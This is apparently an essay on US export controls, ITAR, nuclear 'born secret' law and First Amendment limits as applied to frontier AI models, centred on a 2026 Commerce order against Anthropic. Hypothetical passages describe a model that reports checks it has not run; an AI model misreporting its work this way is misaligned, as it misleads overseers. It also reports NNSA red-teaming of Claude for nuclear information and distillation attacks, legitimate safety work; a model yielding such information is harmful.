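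Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model explained how to build a cyber weapon whose export BIS restricts, the explanation could be information "necessary" for developing that weapon, and the user would certainly have received it. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they might help someone build. Rozenshtein's theory seems sound for the answers it describes, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* likewise accepts that a model's output can be controlled technology in particular cases. But the theory would support a control on dangerous answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

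The government would likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough answers amount to a copy, giving someone access to the model could be equivalent to releasing it. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, because it has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by again citing object code, which the regulations leave out of the deemed-export rule even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. So the possibility of laboriously extracting a technology does not make every use of it a release.

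This seems right for ordinary users. Even someone who successfully distills a model may never learn the original's technology, because the distilled model has its own weights and imitates the original's behavior. The government's case would be stronger against a rival laboratory sending millions of systematic queries, but the June order treated such a laboratory the same as an ordinary user, such as a Canadian paralegal.

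For years, BIS did not consider remote access an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated the use of software on a distant server as outside the regulations if the user received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

Congress has been considering a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from anywhere other than the item's location, if the secretary finds that use of the item could pose a serious risk (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*). Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the wording would also cover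 a hosted model subject to the EAR, and even a foreign employee in San Francisco using a server in another state.

Supporters describe the bill as closing a loophole (FDD Action, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), which implies that existing law does not cover remote access. A vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, though it is consistent with BIS's earlier advice. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November, and it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

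BIS issued a rule in November without waiting for the bill. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, because BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was outside the EAR. BIS maintains that the restriction has applied since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some mockery.

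The new rule gives the government only limited help in controlling models. It puts conditions on exported hardware, and remote customers matter because they make the hardware's use unacceptable. When a model on a server in Virginia answers questions, no hardware or weights leave the country, so the government would still have to show that the answer, or access to the model, is an export.

The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the Harvard Law Review essay finds sanctions law an even weaker tool than export controls. This is partly because Congress has barred the use of the emergency powers behind sanctions to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

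### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The only known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada that had built its litigation software on Fable 5. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Its main argument was that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of the firm's lawyers complaining that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

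A company challenging a future order would face the same timing problem if the government lifted the order before a judge ruled. It would also have few legal grounds, because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to sue federal agencies over arbitrary or poorly supported decisions. The company would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

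Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer thinks negotiation may well be faster for other companies too. The power therefore remains useful to the government even though no court has tested its legality. When asked in July how officials could get the next developer to cooperate with voluntary pre-release testing, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

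### How restricted access can become secrecy

An export license requirement restricts who may receive something, while a secrecy order forbids the owner to disclose it to almost anyone. Anthropic announced the June order the day it arrived, described its models in detail and argued with the government in public. Export rules also let Americans share unclassified technology with each other, and a company can normally end the control by publishing the technology.

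It is less clear whether a company could publish after receiving an is-informed letter. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights online on June 13, it could have argued that published software is outside the EAR, and the government could have argued that the posting was itself an unlicensed export to every country. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the published-information exclusion might have helped Anthropic even without such a posting, because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems optimistic, since the public could use the model but could not obtain or pass on the software.

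Secrecy arises more clearly from the government's own records, because BIS does not publish is-informed letters. The public could read the June letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days later. Publicly traded companies may have to tell investors about a letter that reduces their sales, as Nvidia has done, but a privately held developer could stay quiet and leave its customers and competitors unaware that officials had restricted a model, or why. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. As a more open alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the dangerous capabilities and publish a temporary listing in ECCN 0Y521, a category for items not yet on the regular list.

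Under 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), Commerce must withhold license applications, licenses and related information from the public, even when someone files a freedom-of-information request, unless the secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The congressional committees that oversee export controls can still obtain these records. The duty applies to officials, so applicants may publish their own applications, but most companies have good reason to want confidentiality because it protects their commercial secrets. If licensing of frontier models became routine, outsiders could not normally find out which foreign customers had been approved, on what conditions, or what test results the developer had submitted. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the same subsection to cover permission for remote access.

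Export rules can split a company's research team by nationality. Aerospace and semiconductor firms have long used technology control plans, which specify who may enter which rooms and open which files. Just Security recommends these plans for AI developers, along with logs of employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that nobody had stored. Each license application for a deemed export covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work while BIS decides. Some license exceptions help nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

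The rules could affect many people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, though the rules cover a smaller share because citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, wherever they were born. Even a team with only a few restricted members has to hold some meetings without them and keep some results from them, and its American members have to remember what they may not tell their colleagues. According to a report in The Information cited by Just Security, administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether but dropped the idea from the June 2 executive order after companies objected.

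The four items in a letter like Anthropic's would have different effects on the imaginary developer, which has foreign researchers and no government contract.

| Item | With no letter | After a letter naming the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign staff can generally work with them | Each foreign employee needs a license |
| Training method | Subject to the EAR while proprietary, outside them once published | Probably unaffected, unless the letter also names the method |
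| Dangerous-capability test result | The company can publish a summary, though raw output from the test may be controlled technology | Foreign staff cannot run the test without a license, but the company can still publish the summary |
| Safety finding | The company can publish it | The company can publish it, but foreign researchers cannot check it on the model |

The company could still warn its customers that the model sometimes reports checks it has not run. But the foreign researcher who found the fault could no longer test a fix, and laboratories abroad would have to rely on the company's assurance that it worked.

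## When a military AI model becomes a controlled defense article

Military technology falls under a separate and stricter set of export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department writes under the Arms Export Control Act. The ITAR as they stood in November 2026 almost certainly cover an AI model trained to guide a missile, but not the general-purpose model it was adapted from. The ITAR also come closer to outright secrecy than the Commerce Department's EAR, because a company often cannot end the control by publishing its technology.

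### The Munitions List

The ITAR apply to everything on the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories. State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) maintains the list, and the Pentagon must agree to each designation. Anything on the list is a "defense article" under *22 CFR Part 120*. A company needs DDTC's approval to export one to any country unless an exemption applies, and a manufacturer must register with DDTC even if it never exports. Willful violations carry the same maximum penalties as under the EAR.

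The list covers information as well as hardware. The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* covers information needed to design, build, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article. It also includes software "directly related" to a defense article, some classified information, and anything under a patent secrecy order. A secrecy order on an AI training method would therefore make that method subject to the ITAR. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

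The ITAR also regulate "defense services", which include helping a foreign person to design, test, repair or use a defense article. A company can provide such a service without sending anyone a file.

Some entries on the list name a particular item, such as the F-47 fighter. Others are "catch-all" entries for unnamed parts "specially designed" for a listed item. Under the eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, any part or software for use in or with a defense article meets the basic test. The rule then excludes several groups, including products developed for both military and civilian equipment, and general-purpose products developed with no particular equipment in mind. To claim either exclusion, a company needs documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts.

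A firm that does not know whether its product falls under the ITAR or the EAR can file a commodity jurisdiction request with the State Department's DDTC. DDTC consults the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, and looks at the product's design history, function and performance. The intended use after export is not, by itself, a factor, so a firm cannot get a ruling that the EAR applies simply by showing that its customers are civilians. DDTC must give the firm a preliminary response within ten working days, and after 45 days without a final answer the firm may ask for faster handling. A ruling that the EAR applies lasts only until the State Department changes the US Munitions List or rules again.

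### How the ITAR differ from Commerce's rules

Under the EAR, a deemed export is based only on the foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it is based on every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, plus any where the person is a permanent resident. A Canadian engineer who gave up Syrian citizenship years ago is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Syrian under the ITAR. Until October 1, 2026, State had a policy of denying licenses for Syria. It now decides them case by case, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department Of State Proposes Slate Of Revisions To The ITAR* (2026). A former citizen of China still faces a policy of denial.

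The ITAR would also make it harder for a developer to defend showing controlled weights to foreign staff. Under the EAR, the developer might argue that weights are like object code, but the ITAR's definition of software does not separate object code from source code.

The two regimes differ most on publication. Publishing unclassified technology usually frees it from the EAR, but the ITAR's "public domain" exclusion lists specific channels, including bookstores, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States and release with the responsible agency's approval. Websites are not on the list. Fundamental research qualifies only at accredited American universities, so a company laboratory cannot use that route even if it publishes everything. If a developer posted technical data online, State could treat the posting as an unlicensed export because foreign readers could see it. Friling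 Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* calls the exclusion narrow and warns that improper disclosure may be a violation. The encryption lawsuits *Bernstein* and *Junger* tested how far export rules may restrict publication.

State can also attach heavier conditions to a license. It can revoke or amend one without notice whenever it considers this advisable, and it checks on foreign recipients through a program called Blue Lantern. Another ITAR provision in the eCFR requires an applicant seeking to export classified technical data to supply a nontransfer and use certificate signed by the applicant, the foreign recipient, the end user and the foreign government. Like Commerce, State normally withholds license applications from the public, but it ordinarily discloses the countries involved and the types and quantities of defense articles it has licensed.

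Like the EAR, however, the ITAR let Americans share unclassified technical data with each other inside the United States without a license.

### A general model and its missile version

Suppose the imaginary developer adapts its general model for an American missile maker. The missile maker supplies recordings from the infrared seeker in the missile's nose. The developer fine-tunes the model, training it further on these recordings, to produce a version that can tell aircraft from decoy flares. The developer's testers then write an evaluation report.

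To classify each item, the company first looks for an entry on the list that names it. If no entry does, the company checks the catch-all entries and then checks whether the item is technical data for something else on the list. An item that fits none of these categories normally falls under the EAR.

**The general model** avoids control at all three steps. No entry is known to name general-purpose AI models. Because the company built this model for any customer, the general-purpose release protects it from the catch-all entries, provided the company kept its marketing plans and design documents. The model is also not directly related to any particular weapon.

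**The seeker recordings** are probably the first of the four to come under the ITAR, before any training starts. They become technical data at the third step if they reveal how the seeker performs or if engineers need them to develop or modify it. The developer's foreign researchers then could not clean or label them without a license. Friling Law gives similar examples of controlled training data, such as data containing targeting parameters or a weapon's performance specifications.

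**The fine-tuned model** has no entry of its own, but it probably comes under control at the second or third step. It is software for use in a missile, and the company made it knowing that, so the general-purpose release does not apply. The release for software that matches an unlisted product already in production probably does not apply either. Fine-tuning leaves the architecture unchanged, but that release also requires the same function and performance, and the company made the new version because the general model could not do the job. Even if no catch-all entry covers software for this missile, the model is technical data if it is "directly related" to the missile. Part 120 does not define that phrase, which leaves DDTC considerable discretion.

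Whether **the evaluation report** is controlled depends on its level of detail. The ITAR exclude basic marketing information and general system descriptions from technical data, so the company could say that the model distinguishes aircraft from flares. A breakdown of errors by range, weather and type of flare is probably technical data, because it would help an engineer improve the seeker or an enemy defeat it. If the testers found that the missile version sometimes reports checks it has not run, they could try to reproduce the fault on the general model and publish that result without describing the missile.

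The general model does not become controlled just because the company made a military version of it. But a defense article stays under the ITAR after someone builds it into an unlisted product. If the developer used the seeker recordings to train its next commercial model, DDTC could therefore argue that the new model contained controlled technical data. The company could not remove the recordings from the weights as it could remove a physical part. The argument would be strong if the model could reproduce the recordings or perform the seeker's function, and weak if the recordings had left no usable trace in it. There is no known public ruling on this question, so a cautious developer would keep military training data and models entirely separate from its commercial ones.

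The State Department has dealt with a similar problem in aircraft. In August 2026 it issued a rule that removed certain aircraft from the US Munitions List even though they had been modified to carry controlled survivability equipment, which protects them from attack (State Department, 2026). KPMG (2026) notes that the equipment, its technical data and directly related services stay under the ITAR. State can therefore control an addition without controlling the product that carries it, but here it needed a special rule to do so.

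Removing the military parts of a product may not free it from control either. In a proposed rule of October 1, 2026, State considered a helicopter designed to carry munitions but now used only to fight fires. Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that the helicopter would stay on the list even without its weapons, because its airframe is still strong enough to carry them. By the same reasoning, deleting the missile software around the fine-tuned model would not be enough if the model's weights still let it recognize targets. The developer would do better to return to its unmodified copy of the general model.

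### List entries and guidance that bear on AI

The closest known entry to an AI analysis model is Category XI(b), which covers software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that analyzes and produces information from the electromagnetic spectrum. If the developer had trained its model to identify enemy radars from intercepted signals for an intelligence agency, this entry would probably cover it at the first step.

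Another entry covers autonomy regardless of the kind of software used. *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand the U.S. Munitions List and Signal Further Expansion* (Stagg, 2025) describes a new control on large uncrewed vessels designed to operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles.

The State Department does not appear to have published guidance on when an AI model falls under the ITAR, and no enforcement case about one is publicly known. Friling Law's survey cites neither, but it argues that AI for identifying targets or guiding weapons is unlikely to count as commercially separable from the weapon, which seems right. It also suggests that adapting or modifying a system for a listed weapon is enough to bring it under the ITAR, which is too broad because the current definition excludes some dual-use and general-purpose software.

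### Helping a foreign military use an ordinary model

An ordinary model is not a defense article, so selling a foreign army access to it for translation or payroll is not a defense service. Helping the army use the model with its weapons can be one. Under the eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, assisting foreign persons in the operation or use of a defense article is a defense service, even if the model itself is not on the U.S. Munitions List. If one of the company's engineers helped a Norwegian crew connect the model to an American missile battery and improve its choice of targets, the company would need approval. Friling Law warns that help given in video meetings or whiteboard sessions can count as a defense service.

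Military training also counts as a defense service, even if it involves no defense article. The definition includes informal instruction of foreign forces and "military advice". A prompt-writing lesson that the company also gives to banks is probably not military training, but a course on using the model to plan an air campaign probably is. For cases in between, the company can ask DDTC for an advisory opinion, though it would not bind the State Department.

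The law is less clear when the help comes from the model. A foreign mechanic might ask a hosted model how to repair a listed jet engine and get a good answer without any of the developer's employees knowing. The definition refers to "furnishing" assistance and does not address automated help. A developer that had configured the service for the mechanic's air force would face much more legal risk than one whose public chatbot happened to answer. The Pentagon's use of commercial models on classified networks does not raise the issue unless a foreign person is involved.

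Stagg reported in 2025 that DDTC was proposing to expand the scope of defense services, although the agency had long recognized that the existing scope was "overly broad".

### Whether the list could expand to frontier models

State could extend the ITAR to frontier models quickly. It tests whether a new item provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage", and a model that can break into defended networks arguably does. Category XXI of the US Munitions List lets officials control an unlisted item while they amend the list. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that DDTC notifies a company, usually the manufacturer, that its product falls in this category and issues a unique number for the determination. Stagg says the category was rarely used until recently, but finds that it produced several of the controls State added in 2025, on items ranging from greases to underwater vehicles.

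State does not have to consult the public before amending the list either, because it treats the ITAR as a foreign affairs function exempt from the usual rulemaking procedure. The wording that brings intelligence-analysis software into Category XI(b) began as a "temporary" change in July 2015. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended it to August 2028, again without notice and comment. A developer would have trouble challenging such a change in court, because State also regards its decisions under the ITAR as excluded from review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

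A listing could also let the government avoid relying on the doubtful claim behind Commerce's June order against Anthropic, that foreign access to a hosted model is an export of technology. If the model were a defense article, State could argue that running it for a foreign customer helps that customer use a defense article, and is therefore a defense service. State would not have to show that the model's answers revealed anything about the model.

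But the practical objections to listing frontier models are strong. The ITAR suit a market with a few known buyers, while a popular AI model has so many foreign users that a company could hardly get approval for each. Even close allies would lose most of their access. Australia and the United Kingdom have a special exemption, but DLA Piper (2026) puts the number of authorized users there at just over 700, and the ITAR's retransfer limits still apply to what they make from American technical data. On November 17, 2026, the State Department announced a planned general license for transfers to trusted partner governments, according to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026). As announced, the license would help foreign defense ministries more than foreign hospitals or software companies.

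Recent policy also points toward a shorter list. The October 2026 proposal would remove items such as most radar altimeters and many submarine parts. Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* reports that State asked which listed items are in normal commercial use or so widely available abroad that they no longer give a critical advantage. Public comments were due by November 30. Law-firm summaries mention no new entry for AI. The proposal would clarify that a description of what a product does is not controlled if it does not explain how, which should make short public summaries of military AI tests somewhat safer to publish.

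Another reason for caution is that State must give Congress at least 30 days' notice before removing anything from the list. State could issue licenses or suspend parts of the rules in the meantime, but it could not formally remove a model from the list as quickly as Commerce lifted its June order.

A narrow entry for models with specified military or cyber abilities is therefore more likely than one for all frontier models. The objection about commercial use would also be weaker if State exempted ordinary customers. State did something similar in 2025, when it listed certain underwater vehicles but exempted some smaller ones for activities such as scientific research. Stagg expects more such exemptions, which would let State list dual-use products without stopping all their civilian uses. A developer under such an entry might keep most of its foreign customers but still need government approval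 to publish the model's weights or detailed research on how it works.

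## Whether the government can make private research secret

American law treats private knowledge as secret from the moment someone creates it only when it concerns nuclear weapons and materials. Patent secrecy orders require a patent application, and the export rules let Americans share unclassified technology with each other. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, would be the main obstacle to such a law, or to officials asking a court to block a research paper without one.

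### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data, and its 1954 successor still governs it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines the category as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes anything the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or paid for the work. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify it first.

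Under the Energy Department's section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Can information generated by private entities*, as it stood in May 2025, only the secretary or deputy secretary could classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and had to do so in writing. The department then had to announce the decision publicly, without giving details. (It amended this part of its regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, in the summer of 2026.) A physicist who works out a bomb design at home has therefore produced information that meets the statute's definition of Restricted Data, but the rule suggests that the department would not treat her notes as secret until the secretary or deputy secretary classified them in writing.

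The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies the penalties to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully". Disclosing it to anyone, including another American, with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation carries up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. If the person intends that result, the maximum is life in prison.

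Prosecutors rarely use these provisions, partly because a trial could reveal more secrets. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli contact. The documents included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance, as it did in 1979 against *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the Energy Department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

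In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to publish the restricted parts of an article. He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he found that it contained concepts missing from the public record that could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. His main reason was that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war, whereas the country could later repair the damage to press freedom if he wrongly silenced the magazine. He also saw no reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

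The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren replied that those papers described events at least three years old, that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and that this time Congress had passed a specific law. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without the law, because the harm was likely to be direct, immediate and irreparable. That remark matters for AI because the government has no specific law to cite there.

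The defendants later asked the federal district court in western Wisconsin to lift the injunction because the key concepts were already public. Then a newspaper not bound by the injunction, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right.

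### Nuclear secrets in a chatbot

Restricted Data is defined by its content, so a correct and still secret bomb design would presumably qualify even if a chatbot wrote it. But most of an AI developer's staff lack clearances and cannot tell whether such a design is correct, and a government expert who confirmed it could be disclosing a secret.

Anthropic dealt with this by letting the government do the testing. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of the company's Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

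Anthropic says that after a year of tests, the NNSA gave it a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA also supplied example prompts and checked whether the classifier had labeled test conversations correctly. The agency kept other information classified, and Anthropic's account omits both the list and what the testers got the models to produce. To protect its users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts instead of real conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

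In those tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must therefore have been harmful. Such requests are very rare in real traffic, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to everyday use. In practice, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

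The cooperation was voluntary, but the criminal law gives a developer good reason to act on a warning about its model. If the NNSA told a company that its model could reliably produce a secret weapon design, the company could hardly deny having "reason to believe" that foreign governments would benefit. Officials might even argue that the weights themselves were Restricted Data, because the statute covers objects "incorporating" it, though no public case has tested this argument.

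### What the First Amendment protects

Outside the nuclear field, the government would have to rely on a new statute or on a judge's general powers. Its hardest task would be justifying a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. Courts are much more suspicious of these orders than of punishment after publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court applied a heavy presumption against prior restraints and held that the government had not overcome it.

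The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, which only one other justice joined. Stewart would have allowed an order blocking publication only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher treat this as the legal standard. The majority never adopted it, but lower courts would probably give it great weight. Mark and Scher also point out that the papers were already classified when the newspapers got them. Classification did not stop the newspapers from publishing, so the government had to go to court.

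A licensing system can be easier to defend than an outright ban. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts have required when speech needs a license: clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic would have done badly on clear standards, since the department published no criteria for lifting it. The Harvard Law Review essay on that order describes the export exclusion for widely available software as an expression of First Amendment values, but Commerce wrote the exclusion and could try to narrow it.

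In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, courts considered whether these protections extend to software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, but the State Department refused permission for both his paper and his source code. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly left object code out of its ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but told courts to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

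People who have promised the government secrecy have much weaker protection. In 1972, the Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, to submit his writing to the agency before publication. The agency could remove only classified information that was not already public. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take another former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified.

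Several of these rulings have less force than their fame suggests.

| Case | What the court decided | Courts that must follow it today |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* (1971) | The government had not justified stopping the Pentagon Papers | All |
| *Marchetti* (1972) | A former officer must submit his writing for review | Federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas |
| *The Progressive* (1979) | A magazine may not print secret details of the hydrogen bomb | None |
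| *Snepp* (1980) | The government may take the profits of an unreviewed book | All |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Encryption source code is speech, and the licensing rule is an unlawful restraint | None |
| *Junger* (2000) | The First Amendment protects source code | Federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

*Bernstein* is not binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who wrote about the Anthropic order, explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the State Department then settled and let Bernstein publish, and that other courts have cited the opinion widely despite its withdrawal. Still, a frontier developer in San Francisco that wanted to publish its code could not rely on the opinion as settled law in its own circuit.

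### The cryptographers' voluntary review

The NSA sought researchers' voluntary cooperation after its secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai failed in 1978. At the agency's urging, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a Public Cryptography Study Group of academics and officials. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

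For some years many researchers submitted papers, and the NSA seldom objected. But the arrangement depended on a small community that accepted it. As cryptography spread to companies and countries where people had not agreed to the arrangement, researchers gradually stopped submitting papers. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online, and the government took no known action against him. A similar scheme for AI would probably fade sooner, because the field is far larger and much of its research comes from abroad.

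### A training method and a set of weights

The imaginary developer's researchers want to publish their training method as a paper, perhaps with some Python code. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects such algorithms, because people write, discuss and teach them, although a court might give commercial research less protection than academic work. They also think an order against publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government would need hard evidence to justify. Both hold these views even though they support restricting dangerous AI.

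Publishing a better way to train models for long tasks would rarely meet Stewart's test, because a hostile government would first have to train a model with it and then use the model to attack something. Another laboratory might also publish the same idea in the meantime. The government's best reply would be *The Progressive*, where Warren thought it enough that the article could save another country time, but that case involved a weapon whose effects nobody disputed. The government would have a stronger case if a secret test showed that models trained with the method could disable power grids, though a judge would have to rely on evidence that the public could not examine.

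They would also need legal authority. Mark and Scher argue that no agency can classify private AI research under existing law, because the Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. They don't think the Defense Production Act provides that permission, since its purpose is to secure supplies. Their argument seems right for a general classification scheme, but the Justice Department could still ask a judge for a single emergency order, and Warren's remark would encourage it to do so.

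The position would change if the researchers had signed a government secrecy agreement, as people with clearances must. Even then, they could argue that *Marchetti* covers secrets they learned through their access, not a method they invented in their own laboratory. A court would have to examine what they had signed and where the idea came from.

The weights are a harder case. Rozenshtein argues that they are functional objects. People don't use billions of numbers to communicate, so he groups weights with object code rather than source code. He borrows an argument from another law professor, Orin Kerr, that a padlock is not speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to teach them how it works. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion about weights.

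The opposing argument has two versions. One treats the file itself as expression. Writing about a dispute over 3D-printed gun designs, Blackman (2020) argues in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* that the First Amendment protects data, and notes that the Supreme Court has extended it to video games. In that dispute, the State Department ordered the company Defense Distributed to take its gun files offline in 2013, after people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, as Andrew Huang recounts in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. The company sued, but the courts refused to let it repost the files while the case went on.

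The other version treats a model as a tool that people need to speak, learn and do research. The EFF, the civil liberties group that represented Bernstein, argues that restricting AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did. This argument is stronger if a model's answers are speech, but the law on that is unsettled, as Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) stress in *Intentionally Unintentional*. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes an early ruling in which a judge doubted that "words strung together" by a language model are speech.

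Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unreadable, and that a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model. But he replies that most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. That answers the objection for ordinary customers but not for researchers who study a model's internals. It also doesn't help the government defend an order that cuts off cloud access, as the June order did.

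On balance, the government would have a much better chance of stopping the developer from posting its weights than from publishing its method. Even if weights count partly as speech, courts usually apply a less demanding test to rules that target what software does rather than the ideas in it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit called a DVD-unlocking program speech but still upheld an order against posting it. Mark and Scher add that in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful training for terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is imperfect because that ban covered help coordinated with a listed group, whereas a developer that posts its weights makes them available to everyone.

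### What a "born secret" law for AI would have to define

Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as the natural model for classifying AI research, but its central definition would be difficult to copy. Nuclear weapons and bomb fuel are narrow subjects, and a physicist usually knows when she is working on them. An AI training method, however, may improve a legal assistant and a hacking tool equally. Congress could define the secret by the computing power used, by subject, or by what the resulting model can do. A definition based on capabilities would match the danger most closely, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, so a researcher might break the law before she could know that her work was secret.

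The law would therefore have to specify when secrecy begins and whether the researcher must receive notice first. One solution is to require a written decision by a senior official, as the Energy Department's rule for private nuclear work does. This would be fairer than automatic secrecy, but research could leak while officials were deciding.

Congress would also have to decide what happens when someone else discovers or publishes the same thing, a problem that also weakens patent secrecy orders. Nuclear bomb designs are of limited use without scarce materials and a large industry, so restricting access to those gives some protection even after a leak. But anyone with enough chips can use a published training method, and many laboratories abroad have enough.

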